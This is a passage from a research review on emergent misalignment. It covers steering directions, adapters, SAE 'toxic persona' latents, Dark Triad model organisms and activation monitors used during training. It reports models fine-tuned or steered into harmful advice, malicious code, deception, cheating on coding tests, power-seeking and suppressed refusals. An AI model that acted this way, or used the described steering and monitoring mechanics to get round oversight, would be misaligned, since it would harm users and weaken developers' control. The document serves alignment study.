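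Soligo and colleagues also computed separate directions from the answers about gender, medicine and money. Steering with the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. These narrower directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general one, so each may be the general direction with a topic added.

### Nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects

The picture became more complicated when they looked at the smallest amount of training that still causes emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the model with a single *rank-1 adapter*, a small trainable addition to one layer of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapter consists of two vectors, A and B. For an incoming activation x, it adds

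(A · x) B

to the model's activations. The size of the push varies from token to token, but it always lies along B. One would therefore expect B to resemble the misalignment direction, but the cosine between them was only 0.04. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

Perhaps both vectors share a small but important part, and much of the rest doesn't matter. If each has length 1 and projects 0.2 onto a common direction, and the rest is unrelated, their cosine is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Some evidence supports this. Removing the misalignment direction from B reduced misalignment by 30%, even though, with a cosine of 0.04, this removes only 0.04² = 0.16% of B's squared length. Removing the direction from the model's activations at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%, perhaps partly because this also removes whatever the rest of the model had added along that direction.

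The vectors may also start out different and converge in later layers. Suppose a later layer turns an activation (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂). Pushes of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular when they enter this layer, but they leave it as (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which have a cosine of

(1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6

Soligo and colleagues found something similar in the real model. They steered it separately with B and with the misalignment direction, and the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine of 0.42, much higher than for random vectors. Training can push activations almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction and still have a similar effect in later layers, so a low cosine at one layer doesn't rule out a shared cause of bad behaviour further on.

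Abrupt turns in the adapter's vectors during training are a less reliable sign of misalignment. Earlier work had reported that these turns happen as the model becomes misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* found one only in the first of three rounds of training, and concludes that they don't consistently track misaligned behaviour.

Training also taught the models something specific to medicine. In the version with nine adapters, Soligo and colleagues identified six that seemed to carry general misalignment and two that seemed to carry medical misalignment. Strengthening the six made 52% of answers misaligned, none of them about medicine. Strengthening the two medical adapters while reversing the other six lowered misalignment to 13%, but 30% of answers discussed medicine, compared with about 1% normally. This resembles the toy model, in which training strengthens both a shared direction and one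 specific to the training domain. But the two medical adapters seem to carry general misalignment too, because strengthening them alone made 75% of answers misaligned, and most of those weren't about medicine.

### Why the broad lesson wins

A model could fit the medical training data just as well by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally otherwise. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, a research update by the same team, investigates why this doesn't happen. The team published the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

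Training a model to be bad only at medicine was surprisingly difficult. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. When the training data also included good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. With enough good advice to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

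The team succeeded by adding a penalty to the training objective:

loss = error on the bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

*KL divergence* measures how much the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the original model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, the model sometimes seemed just as narrowly misaligned, but it had also learned general misalignment too weakly to show in its answers, and scaling up the learned change made it broadly misaligned.

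They then compared narrow and general solutions in three ways.

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each learned change to different sizes and measured how well the model fitted the medical data. The general solution fitted better with a smaller change.
- **Stability.** They replaced part of each learned change x with perpendicular noise y, using x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy. At every noise level ε, the narrow solution's fit worsened more.
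- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

A shared direction would explain the difference in efficiency. In the toy model, a narrow solution can't use the good–bad direction g, so it needs a larger push along the other directions. The general push has length 0.8 and changes the trained behaviour by 0.64. A push without g must be 37% longer, at 1.10, to produce the same change.

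However, the comparison was bound to favour the general solution somewhat, because ordinary training minimises only the error on the medical answers, while the penalty makes the model sacrifice some of that fit to behave normally elsewhere. Further training is the more informative test, because the model could have kept the narrow solution after the penalty was removed. Zhang and colleagues also looked for stable alternatives by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice, but found no version that fitted the data equally well and was meaningfully less misaligned.

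One of the researchers suggested in the comments that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is about medicine, and that even rare failures of this test are expensive. Suppose a general model gives every bad medical answer a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. A narrow model gives 95% of them a probability of 0.6, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives them 0.001. Its average loss is

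0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.83

so it does worse overall despite doing better on most examples. A commenter doubted that this happens much, since models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

Another commenter noted that the bad advice came from a model following a short instruction to be subtly harmful. A model may learn that instruction more easily than a conditional rule, and in this commenter's experience, changing a model's personality generally takes less data than teaching it such a rule. Neither explanation requires an axis that covers every kind of good and bad. The team leaves open why models have such an efficient representation of misalignment.

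### One example of harmful code

Finding a general direction might not take thousands of examples. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, used just one. He gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B a request for a web server and the beginning of a program, then used gradient descent to find a vector that made the model continue with a particular piece of harmful code. He did this for four pieces of code, one of which deletes every file on the server.

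He then added these vectors to the model's activations while it answered the usual questions about wishes, boredom and ruling the world. The vectors alone often made the model refuse, so he also added a vector that suppresses refusal. With one of the four vectors, 17 of 100 answers about whom to invite to dinner mentioned Hitler. None did without steering, or with only the refusal-suppressing vector. The refusal-suppressing vector alone did affect some answers, particularly on questions about gender roles, but it caused much less misalignment than the combination.

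This seems to conflict with Betley et al.'s finding that emergent misalignment needs varied training data. A comment on the post suggests that fine-tuning can memorise a few examples, whereas a single vector added to every activation can't. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* supports this explanation, since repeated training on about four examples could produce a narrow model when the adapter was small.

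The four vectors weren't the same, however, and their cosines with one another ranged from 0.217 to 0.374. Dunefsky also optimised a vector to make the model answer a question about passing the time with an answer about killing all humans. Its cosines with the code vectors were only 0.080 to 0.115. These are well above chance but lower than the cosines among the code vectors, so much of what the code vectors share must be specific to malicious code. Stronger steering also supports this conclusion. As Dunefsky increased the strength of one vector, answers about ruling the world went from suppressing dissent to hacking and computer code.

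Less obviously malicious code didn't seem to work, which Dunefsky attributes to the model being weaker than GPT-4o. So the experiment shows that a vector for obviously harmful code can affect unrelated answers, but it provides little evidence about subtler faults.

### Shared attention heads and weights

Two models could have similar directions but produce them with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared *attention heads*, the components of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and computed a misalignment direction for each.

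To rank the heads, they copied one head's output at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. They tested 368 heads in each model, and three of the top five were the same in all three models. Random rankings would almost never have even one top-five head in common.

They then replaced each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with the original model's versions. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

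| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, especially in the finance and sports models. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so the exact figures could change a lot with other questions. Coherence didn't fall, so the replacement probably didn't just break the models.

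The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Replacing them with the original model's versions made a fine-tuned model favour fixed misaligned answers less. Using another fine-tuned model's versions instead restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the lost effect. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test whether these swaps also change the answers models write.

Some of this agreement comes from the study's design. The three models started from the same weights, and Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model. Small changes to a model should barely affect how it processes the same text, so the directions would probably be similar even if training had affected the models differently. The behavioural effect of replacing the heads doesn't have this weakness.

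Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that a very small share of a model's weights is critical for answering harmful requests. Removing the weights they had identified using one type of harm also reduced harmful answers of other types, while the model could still recognise and explain harm. This is good evidence for a mechanism that produces many kinds of harmful answers and is separate from the model's ability to recognise harm.

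They found a sparse set of weights for emergent misalignment too. Removing these weights before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment. In most cases, removing weights identified from one subject also reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on another. Unlike the models in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, theirs still learned the narrow bad behaviour, which suggests that narrow bad behaviour and broad misalignment can be separated.

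But removing the weights for answering harmful requests didn't reduce emergent misalignment. If a single bad direction controlled both behaviors, we would expect them to share at least some weights. More likely, complying with a harmful request and volunteering harm to an innocent user depend largely on different parts of the model.

### Neighbours without an axis

Shared parts could also arise because a language model represents far more features than it has dimensions (*superposition*), so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Strengthening one feature then also strengthens others that point in a similar direction.

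Gouki Minegishi and colleagues apply this idea to emergent misalignment in *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared the training data with a harmful direction and confirmed that a shared geometric space pushes the model's output towards harm.

Neighbouring features can overlap without all sharing one axis. Suppose the features for insecure code, hacking and tyranny lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. Hacking has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other two, but insecure code and tyranny have a cosine of −0.5 with each other. Training on insecure code would then encourage hacking and discourage tyranny. If there were a shared axis, we would expect all bad behaviours to overlap positively, whereas under superposition alone we would expect effects to weaken as the angle between features grows,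 and they could reverse.

### Where the directions diverge

The studies that found the closest agreement mostly compared models trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues added insecure code, unpopular tastes, and versions of the medical and taste datasets rewritten as code. They computed misalignment directions as Soligo's team did and averaged the cosines over layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
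|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions agreed closely when the datasets were conversational and poorly when one was code. Even the same medical advice gave a much lower cosine after Li and colleagues rewrote it as code. The cosine between medical advice and insecure code stayed between −0.10 and 0.02 at every layer, so convergence in later layers can't easily explain the low agreement.

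Ablation also failed to transfer. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. The comparison doesn't include a random direction, so it's unclear how much of the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction. Still, if that direction carried misalignment in every model, removing it should have lowered the rate.

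This is a serious problem for the idea that all emergent misalignment follows one direction, especially because insecure code is the original example. However, a direction made by subtracting averages captures every average difference between misaligned and aligned answers. If the insecure-code model's misaligned answers contain more code, which Betley and colleagues' results make plausible, much of its direction may represent code. A smaller part of it could still be shared with the other models' directions.

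There is some evidence that differently fine-tuned models share part of their shift but not all of it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six datasets and trained classifiers to predict harmful behaviour from each model's activations. In a preliminary analysis, classifiers trained on one model also worked well on the others. But the three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice said they resembled a misaligned AI rather than an aligned one in at least 96% of trials, while the three trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never did. In every model, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly perpendicular.

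A draft analysis of six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B argues that there are several independent kinds of misalignment. The models' vectors formed three groups: two medical models with a cosine of 0.853, a finance and a sports model with 0.746, and a profane and a malicious model with 0.412. Only 5.6% of a medical vector's squared length lay in the plane containing the profane and malicious vectors. The medical and profane vectors also had a cosine of −0.235, whereas a shared axis would give a positive cosine.

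The draft presents several tests of independence, but they provide much less evidence than separate tests would, because the angles, projections and principal components all come from the same fifteen cosines between six vectors. The vectors compare activations on harmful and neutral *prompts*, so they may reflect how each model processes a harmful request instead of what makes it misbehave. The analyst also chose the layer separately for each model, which could lower the cosines between the models' vectors. Finally, the separation of medicine from finance and sports conflicts with the close agreement that Soligo's and Li's teams found in other models.

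The vectors also transferred unequally between models from different research groups. Effectiveness was 57% to 64% when the analyst's own profane and malicious vectors steered another group's advice models, but only 12% to 15% in the other direction. The draft takes this to mean that some training produces more general misalignment, but the measure itself could create the difference:

effectiveness = rise in misalignment in the other model / rise in the vector's own model

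Suppose two vectors each raise misalignment by 6 percentage points in the other group's model, but one raises it by 10 points in its own model and the other by 50. Dividing the effect in the other group's model by the effect in the vector's own model gives an effectiveness of 60% for the first and 12% for the second. A vector that makes any model swear could also appear to transfer well, because automatic judges can mistake swearing for misalignment.

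The draft is therefore weak evidence that there are exactly three mechanisms. It also suggests, more modestly, that fine-tuning on profanity changes a model differently from fine-tuning on bad medical advice. That is easier to accept, and it fits the models' behaviour.

### Harm or badness in general?

Nearly all of these comparisons use datasets in which the assistant's answers could hurt someone. Bad medical, financial and sports advice can cause injury or loss, and malicious code can destroy data. A direction common to these datasets may represent harm to the user and be unrelated to ugly art, bad grammar or arithmetic errors. It could equally represent a character who wants to cause harm, as work on features for a "toxic persona" suggests.

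Li and colleagues' result for unpopular tastes is the main exception. Training on harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, gave a misalignment direction whose cosine similarity with the one from medical training was 0.80. But the calculation compares misaligned answers with aligned ones after training, when the model trained on tastes also gives harmful answers. The similarity therefore shows that the two models represent harmful answers in much the same way, but doesn't show that bad taste and harm share a general good–bad direction.

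To test whether the shared direction represents good versus bad in general or only harm, researchers could take a model not fine-tuned on harmful data and compute a direction from text that is bad but harmless, such as clumsy prose or incorrect arithmetic. They could then block that direction while training the model on bad medical advice. This should reduce broad misalignment if the shared direction is general, but change little if it represents only harm.

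## Badness, a character or lost helpfulness: what the shared shift represents

Training on different kinds of harmful advice shifts a model in similar directions. Those directions could represent badness in general, a malicious character, or the loss of the helpful assistant that developers trained the model to be. The most detailed evidence that they represent a character comes from OpenAI, whose researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after bad training.

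### The "toxic persona"

They used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool that breaks activations down into features called *latents*. It approximates each activation a as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a very long list:

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and zᵢ is how active it is. Nearly all the zᵢ are zero for any one token. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and allowed only 64 to be active at once. Researchers work out what a latent represents by looking at the text that activates it, so they don't have to choose a concept in advance.

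Wang's team gave 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after training it on wrong answers. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose, took the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each. They then kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest was latent #10, which OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen in 1941 laughing about firing on a crowd and a schemer in a Harry Potter story planning a forced marriage. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and most strongly on those that tell the model to play a character without limits. It distinguished these from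 other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

Steering GPT-4o up along this latent made it sound like a comic-book villain. When offered a wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering misaligned models down along the latent removed almost all the misalignment in those trained on insecure code, but less of it in those trained on bad legal advice.

Steering the original model up along this latent also improved its fit to every wrong-advice dataset and worsened its fit to almost every correct-advice dataset. A model can therefore fit wrong advice better just by becoming more like this character, which suggests why training on wrong advice would strengthen the latent.

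Reinforcement learning provides further support. Wang's team rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for its own wrong answers. The model became misaligned, although a reward contains far less information than thousands of answers written by another model. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

### Is the latent a character or just badness?

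The texts that activate the latent contain both a speaker and bad conduct, so the latent could respond to either. The comparison with other jailbreaks helps separate the two, because those often ask for harm too. But the team counted a prompt as a persona jailbreak only if its character was transgressive. A cleaner test would measure the latent on kind characters and on bad text with no speaker, such as a page of incorrect sums.

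The other nine latents look more like styles of speech than degrees of badness. Several respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. The ninth latent on the list comes closest to a plain judgment that something is bad. It responds to scathing reviews and is associated with words such as "dreadful" and "lousy".

The latents also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did increase errors. An axis that covered both truth and conduct should have affected both. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the satire latents and produced more absurd answers, whereas training on subtly wrong advice activated a latent for understatement. No dataset produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any single latent, which counts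 against explaining the shift by a single villainous character as well as by a single axis.

Training on honest mistakes should be a good way to separate badness from malice. Wang's team trained GPT-4o on wrong maths solutions written by people and on insecure functions from real software. Among the models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona latent was not very active. This fits the idea that a model learns what kind of author writes such text, because honest mistakes don't suggest a malicious one.

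However, GPT-4o became incoherent after 5 to 10 training steps on some of this human-written data, so the coherent models may have learned little from it. Zhang and colleagues did find broad misalignment after training on downvoted chemistry answers, most of which were presumably sincere.

### Losing the helpful assistant

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, looked at the latents whose activity *fell* most after bad training. Of the ten that best restored good behaviour when their activity was raised, most relate to answering questions, explaining or giving advice.

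The strongest feature also fell the most. In web text it responds to instructional writing, and in chats it responds most to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Raising it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. We would expect this if bad training had suppressed the assistant.

But lowering many of the assistant latents in the original GPT-4o had only a limited effect on misalignment, and lowering the strongest made its answers more whimsical and abstract. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned-persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it.

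This asymmetry also counts against a single axis. If the toxic persona and the assistant were opposite ends of one axis, pushing GPT-4o away from the assistant would push it towards the toxic persona, and it should have become malicious instead of whimsical. The effect of bad training on the latents is still consistent with a single axis. An SAE latent is normally zero or positive, so an SAE would need two latents to represent the two ends, and bad training would raise one and lower the other, as it did here.

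Another of the ten latents fits a pleasant-unpleasant axis even less well. It responds to sad news and is associated with words such as "tragic" and "devastating". Raising it made misaligned models behave better, though less coherently. Perhaps a solemn tone makes gleeful cruelty less likely. Steering towards "sad" also reduced blackmail in the experiments on Claude.

### Why removing "evil" could make a model worse

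Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, tested valence more directly. They mapped how models represent personality traits, including the Big Five (the standard traits in personality psychology), the Dark Triad (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) and other traits such as sycophancy. Harmful fine-tuning changed the arrangement of these traits very little.

The persona vector for "evil" and a *Semantic Valence Vector*, designed to isolate how socially good or bad a trait is, both strongly affected misalignment. Researchers find a persona vector by comparing a model's activations when a prompt asks it to show a trait with its activations when a prompt asks it to suppress the trait (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Ablating these directions raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying them reduced it below 3%.

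This looks like the opposite of Soligo and colleagues' finding that ablating their misalignment direction restored good behaviour. It also seems odd that amplifying "evil" would make a model better.

The results could be compatible, because ablation sets a projection to zero, which can be better or worse than its value before ablation. Suppose the original model projects to −3 on the evil vector and the fine-tuned model to −1. Fine-tuning has made the model worse, but its projection is still on the good side of zero. Ablation raises the projection to 0, which is closer to evil. If amplifying means multiplying the projection, tripling it returns it to −3. Now suppose the fine-tuned model projects to +2 on Soligo's misalignment direction. Ablating that direction lowers the projection to 0, which is an improvement.

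| Direction | Fine-tuned model | After ablation | After tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil vector | −1 | 0 (worse) | −3 (better) |
| Misalignment direction | +2 | 0 (better) | +6 (worse) |

If amplifying means multiplying the activation's projection onto the vector, the effect is the same whichever way the vector points, so it wouldn't matter that the vector is named "evil". If it means adding a fixed amount of the vector, the result makes sense only if the vector points away from evil.

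The two groups also derived their directions differently. Soligo's team compared the good and bad answers of a model that was already misaligned, so their direction captures what distinguishes those answers. Aneja's team could derive theirs from an ordinary chat model before any harmful training, so ablating those directions might remove a distinction that the fine-tuned model still needs to behave well.

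This reconciliation is speculative. One could test it by measuring the fine-tuned model's projections on both directions, then replacing each projection with the original model's average instead of zero. If it is right, both replacements should reduce misalignment.

Aneja and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that an evaluative direction can control emergent misalignment, because a direction they found before harmful training also worked afterwards. But they found the direction by comparing personality traits, so it could be an axis of good and bad *characters*, unrelated to wrong sums or ugly prose.

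### Do bad traits come as a bundle?

If the shared shift moves a model along a general good–bad axis, its bad traits should increase together, but if the shift moves it toward a character, it should take on whichever traits that character has, which may include some good ones.

The Dark Triad is a useful test because psychologists have studied it at length in people. Its three traits tend to occur together, and all involve pursuing one's own advantage regardless of harm to others. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first studied 318 people and identified inappropriate emotional reactions, such as joy at another person's pain, as the main deficit linking the traits. They then fine-tuned language models on questionnaire items about the traits. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on other tests, in a pattern close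 to the human one.

This shows that a small amount of training can produce a whole antisocial profile. But it is less surprising than the effect of insecure code, because a personality questionnaire describes the character almost directly. The models could also have learned from text about such people which traits go together.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, argue that antisocial traits can be separated. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They then steered the model with the three SAE latents that best distinguished the manipulative answers from the kind ones. The latents' labels were manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

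Steering raised the model's average score on 12 short scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15, where 5 is the most antisocial. Its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4. On an empathy questionnaire, its callousness score doubled while its score for understanding emotions fell only slightly. But it still scored the minimum of 1 on two scenarios about deception, such as hiding a car's defect from a buyer.

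Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model could lie to another player for profit. Steering didn't change the model's choices, but neither did a prompt telling it to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game provides little evidence that steering left deception unchanged.

The scenarios provide better evidence. With the Machiavellian prompt, the average score was 4.83, or 58 out of 60 points. The total couldn't have exceeded 52 if both deception scenarios had stayed at 1, so the prompt must have raised the score on at least one of them, which shows that the score can change. But there are only two such scenarios, and steering increased deceptive behaviour elsewhere. The model became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue (from 2 to 3.6) and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The separation between exploitation and deception is therefore less clean than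 the title suggests.

The three latents had somewhat different effects. "Manipulation", for example, increased exploitation but not aggression, while "acting without consequences" increased aggression and callousness. The combined increase was 0.77, slightly less than the 0.85 sum of the separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32), so the effects are close to additive, as the toy model of fine-tuning assumes. These figures don't support Berg and Lulla's claim that the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate ones.

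If the latents lie along a good–bad axis, steering the other way should make the model better. It lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy but raised narcissism. The share of dilemmas in which the model endorsed unjustified harm also rose from 20% to 40%. These results count against a simple axis, but the experiment included no comparison with random directions, so the increase in endorsed harm might be a side effect of steering in general.

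Wang's team found the opposite combination, deception without much malice. They trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, and it gave no misaligned answers on their main evaluation. But it more often gave confident answers that depended on tools it didn't have. Steering the original model with a latent for deception also made such answers more common, while steering with the toxic persona didn't.

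Power-seeking can also spread without much malice. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 examples of a power-seeking character at work made it seek power in other settings, but with relatively little overt misalignment. Together, these results suggest that bad traits overlap but can spread separately, which a set of characters can explain more easily than a single axis.

### Do models describe themselves as villains?

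If a model has adopted a malicious character, it might describe itself as malicious. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked versions of GPT-4.1 to rate themselves on six scales from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). The original models averaged 0.04, and models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions averaged 0.67.

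All six ratings rose, but by different amounts. The fine-tuned models rated themselves 0.79 for unhelpful, 0.74 for dishonest, 0.73 for misaligned, 0.64 for feared, 0.62 for harmful and 0.52 for evil. The overall rise resembles a halo effect, which we would expect from either a shared axis or a bad character. The unhelpful and dishonest ratings may have changed most because wrong trivia answers are more obviously unhelpful and false than evil.

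With other training data, models' self-descriptions do not match their conduct. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, the insecure-code, security and legal models identified with an aligned AI, unlike the medical, financial and sports models. Yet the security and legal models were among the most harmful. Over ten attempts at each question, the security model gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, and the legal model to 92%.

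The same split appeared when the experimenters showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model chose its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its very harmful ones only 14%. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker split.

These results rule out one consistent villain who openly admits to being evil, but not a deceptive one, since a character who hides security holes might well claim to be trustworthy. If a villain can either admit or deny being evil, we can't use the model's self-descriptions to test whether it has adopted one.

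Activations are more informative. The medical model's direction for harmful behaviour had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the security and legal models, although they described themselves in opposite ways. Models can therefore share much of a direction for harm even when their self-descriptions differ.

The finding that the harm and self-description directions are nearly perpendicular is less informative. The experimenters calculated the self-description direction from the model's activations while it was writing its rating, so that direction might partly represent the words or numbers in the rating.

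*Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that several misaligned models recognised their own outputs only about 50% of the time, which is chance. This may be compatible with the split above, because a model that identifies nearly all its harmful answers as its own, but almost none of its harmless ones, could also average about 50%. Training models to recognise their own outputs, before or after the harmful training, reduced misalignment.

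In the same work, removing Qwen2.5-32B's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", from the harmful training data largely prevented misalignment. The prompt names an identity and gives no examples of bad behaviour, so this result favours an explanation based on character. But if the test questions still included the prompt, the model might have learned to behave badly only when the prompt was absent, much as other models learned to behave badly only when fish came up.

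### A corrupted assistant or the wrong role?

Training could give a model a bad character in two ways. It could corrupt the assistant, so that the model represents the assistant itself as malicious, or it could leave the model's representations of roles intact but make it play the wrong one, such as a villain. Researchers can distinguish these by measuring the activations for many roles before and after training. If the assistant is corrupted, its activations should move more than those of other roles. If the model is playing the wrong role, the activations for the other roles should stay where they were, and the model's default behaviour should move towards one of those roles.

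One comparison across roles found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations largely in one direction, and that the shift was larger for the assistant and the default role than for other roles. Steering against the shift reduced misalignment in Qwen models. This looks more like fine-tuning corrupted the assistant than like it made the model choose the wrong role. But the assistant is usually the speaker in the harmful examples, so we would expect it to shift most either way. A shared good-versus-bad direction would also produce a shift common to many roles.

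In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that misaligned models lose some of their ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. To test this, they had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing different characters, then measured how much the answers varied between characters and within each one. A model could get worse at staying in character while its personality traits keep their arrangement, so the proposal doesn't necessarily contradict Aneja and colleagues' finding that this arrangement survives harmful training.

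A well-established character can also protect a model. *Context Awareness* describes training models to have particular characters before exposing them to harmful data. Most characters strongly protected Llama 3.1 8B, but a sarcastic one made its misalignment much worse. The sarcastic character protected Qwen, however. The models with trained characters also moved less along the misalignment direction. The Llama result fits OpenAI's discovery of sarcasm latents. The Qwen result suggests that a stable character can help even if it isn't especially nice.

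### How to tell an axis from a character

Experiments could distinguish the two explanations in several ways.

- **Traits that are neither good nor bad.** Fictional villains often speak theatrically and have grand plans. If bad medical advice also makes a model more theatrical, a good–bad axis can't easily explain it.
- **Mixed characters.** Researchers could train a model on answers that are cruel but scrupulously honest. An axis predicts that the model will become less honest in other subjects, while a character predicts that it will stay honest.
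- **The same mistakes from different authors.** Researchers could present identical wrong answers as a student's sincere attempts or as sabotage. If the badness of the answers causes the spread, both versions should have similar effects. A character explanation predicts that sabotage will spread much more.
- **Changing the character.** Williams proposes steering a model towards different characters to see whether a supposed sign of positive valence changes with them. For instance, a sign of enjoying abstract debate should get stronger in a philosopher and weaker in an estate agent if it belongs to the character. Similarly, a moral axis should still place cruelty at the bad end when the model plays a villain, whereas Gemma's preference vector moved it towards the preferred end.

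The sabotage test is hard to interpret because a good–bad axis that responds to the whole exchange, including the author's intentions, would also make sabotage spread more. Mixed characters should therefore be the clearest test, since a single axis can't make a model crueller and more honest at the same time.

The two explanations may also both be partly right, because a model could use a good–bad axis to represent characters. Suppose it places each character on two scales, goodness and seriousness, with the assistant at (3, 2), a villain at (−3, 2) and a cynical satirist at (−1, −3). Moving from the assistant to the villain is a shift of (−6, 0), and moving from the assistant to the satirist is a shift of (−4, −5). The cosine between the shifts is

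24 / (6 × √41) = 0.62

Two fine-tuned models could therefore adopt different characters and still shift in similar directions, just because both characters are worse than the assistant. This could explain why misalignment directions overlap so much between models that misbehave in different ways. Removing the goodness component would cancel one model's whole shift towards the villain, but the other model would still become less serious.

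In this example, the axis determines how bad the character is, and the other scale determines what kind of bad character it is. Aneja and colleagues' valence vector could be an axis of this kind. Researchers could test whether the vector is more general by checking whether it also separates correct sums from incorrect ones, and secure code from insecure code, in text that has no character.

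## Monitoring the direction during training and use

If harmful fine-tuning reliably moves a model along some direction, developers could measure that movement during training and stop a bad run early, even if they don't know what the direction represents.

### How a monitor works

Researchers find a direction in the starting model and keep it fixed. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and run each copy on the same list of prompts. They project each copy's average activation onto the direction and raise an alarm if the projection has drifted too far.

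Suppose a toy model's average projection onto a cruel-to-kind direction is 2.0 before training. Three harmless training runs end at 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, so the developer sets an alarm for readings below 1.4. In a new run, the projection is 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 at the first three checkpoints, and the third reading sets off the alarm. Because the prompts never change, the drift must come from the model, not the topic. The check also takes little compute, since the model doesn't have to write answers for a judge to score.

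The method assumes that the direction keeps its meaning while the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for traits such as "evil" kept shifting during a model's original training before they settled. The assumption is therefore safer for fine-tuning a finished model than for training one from scratch.

### Persona vectors

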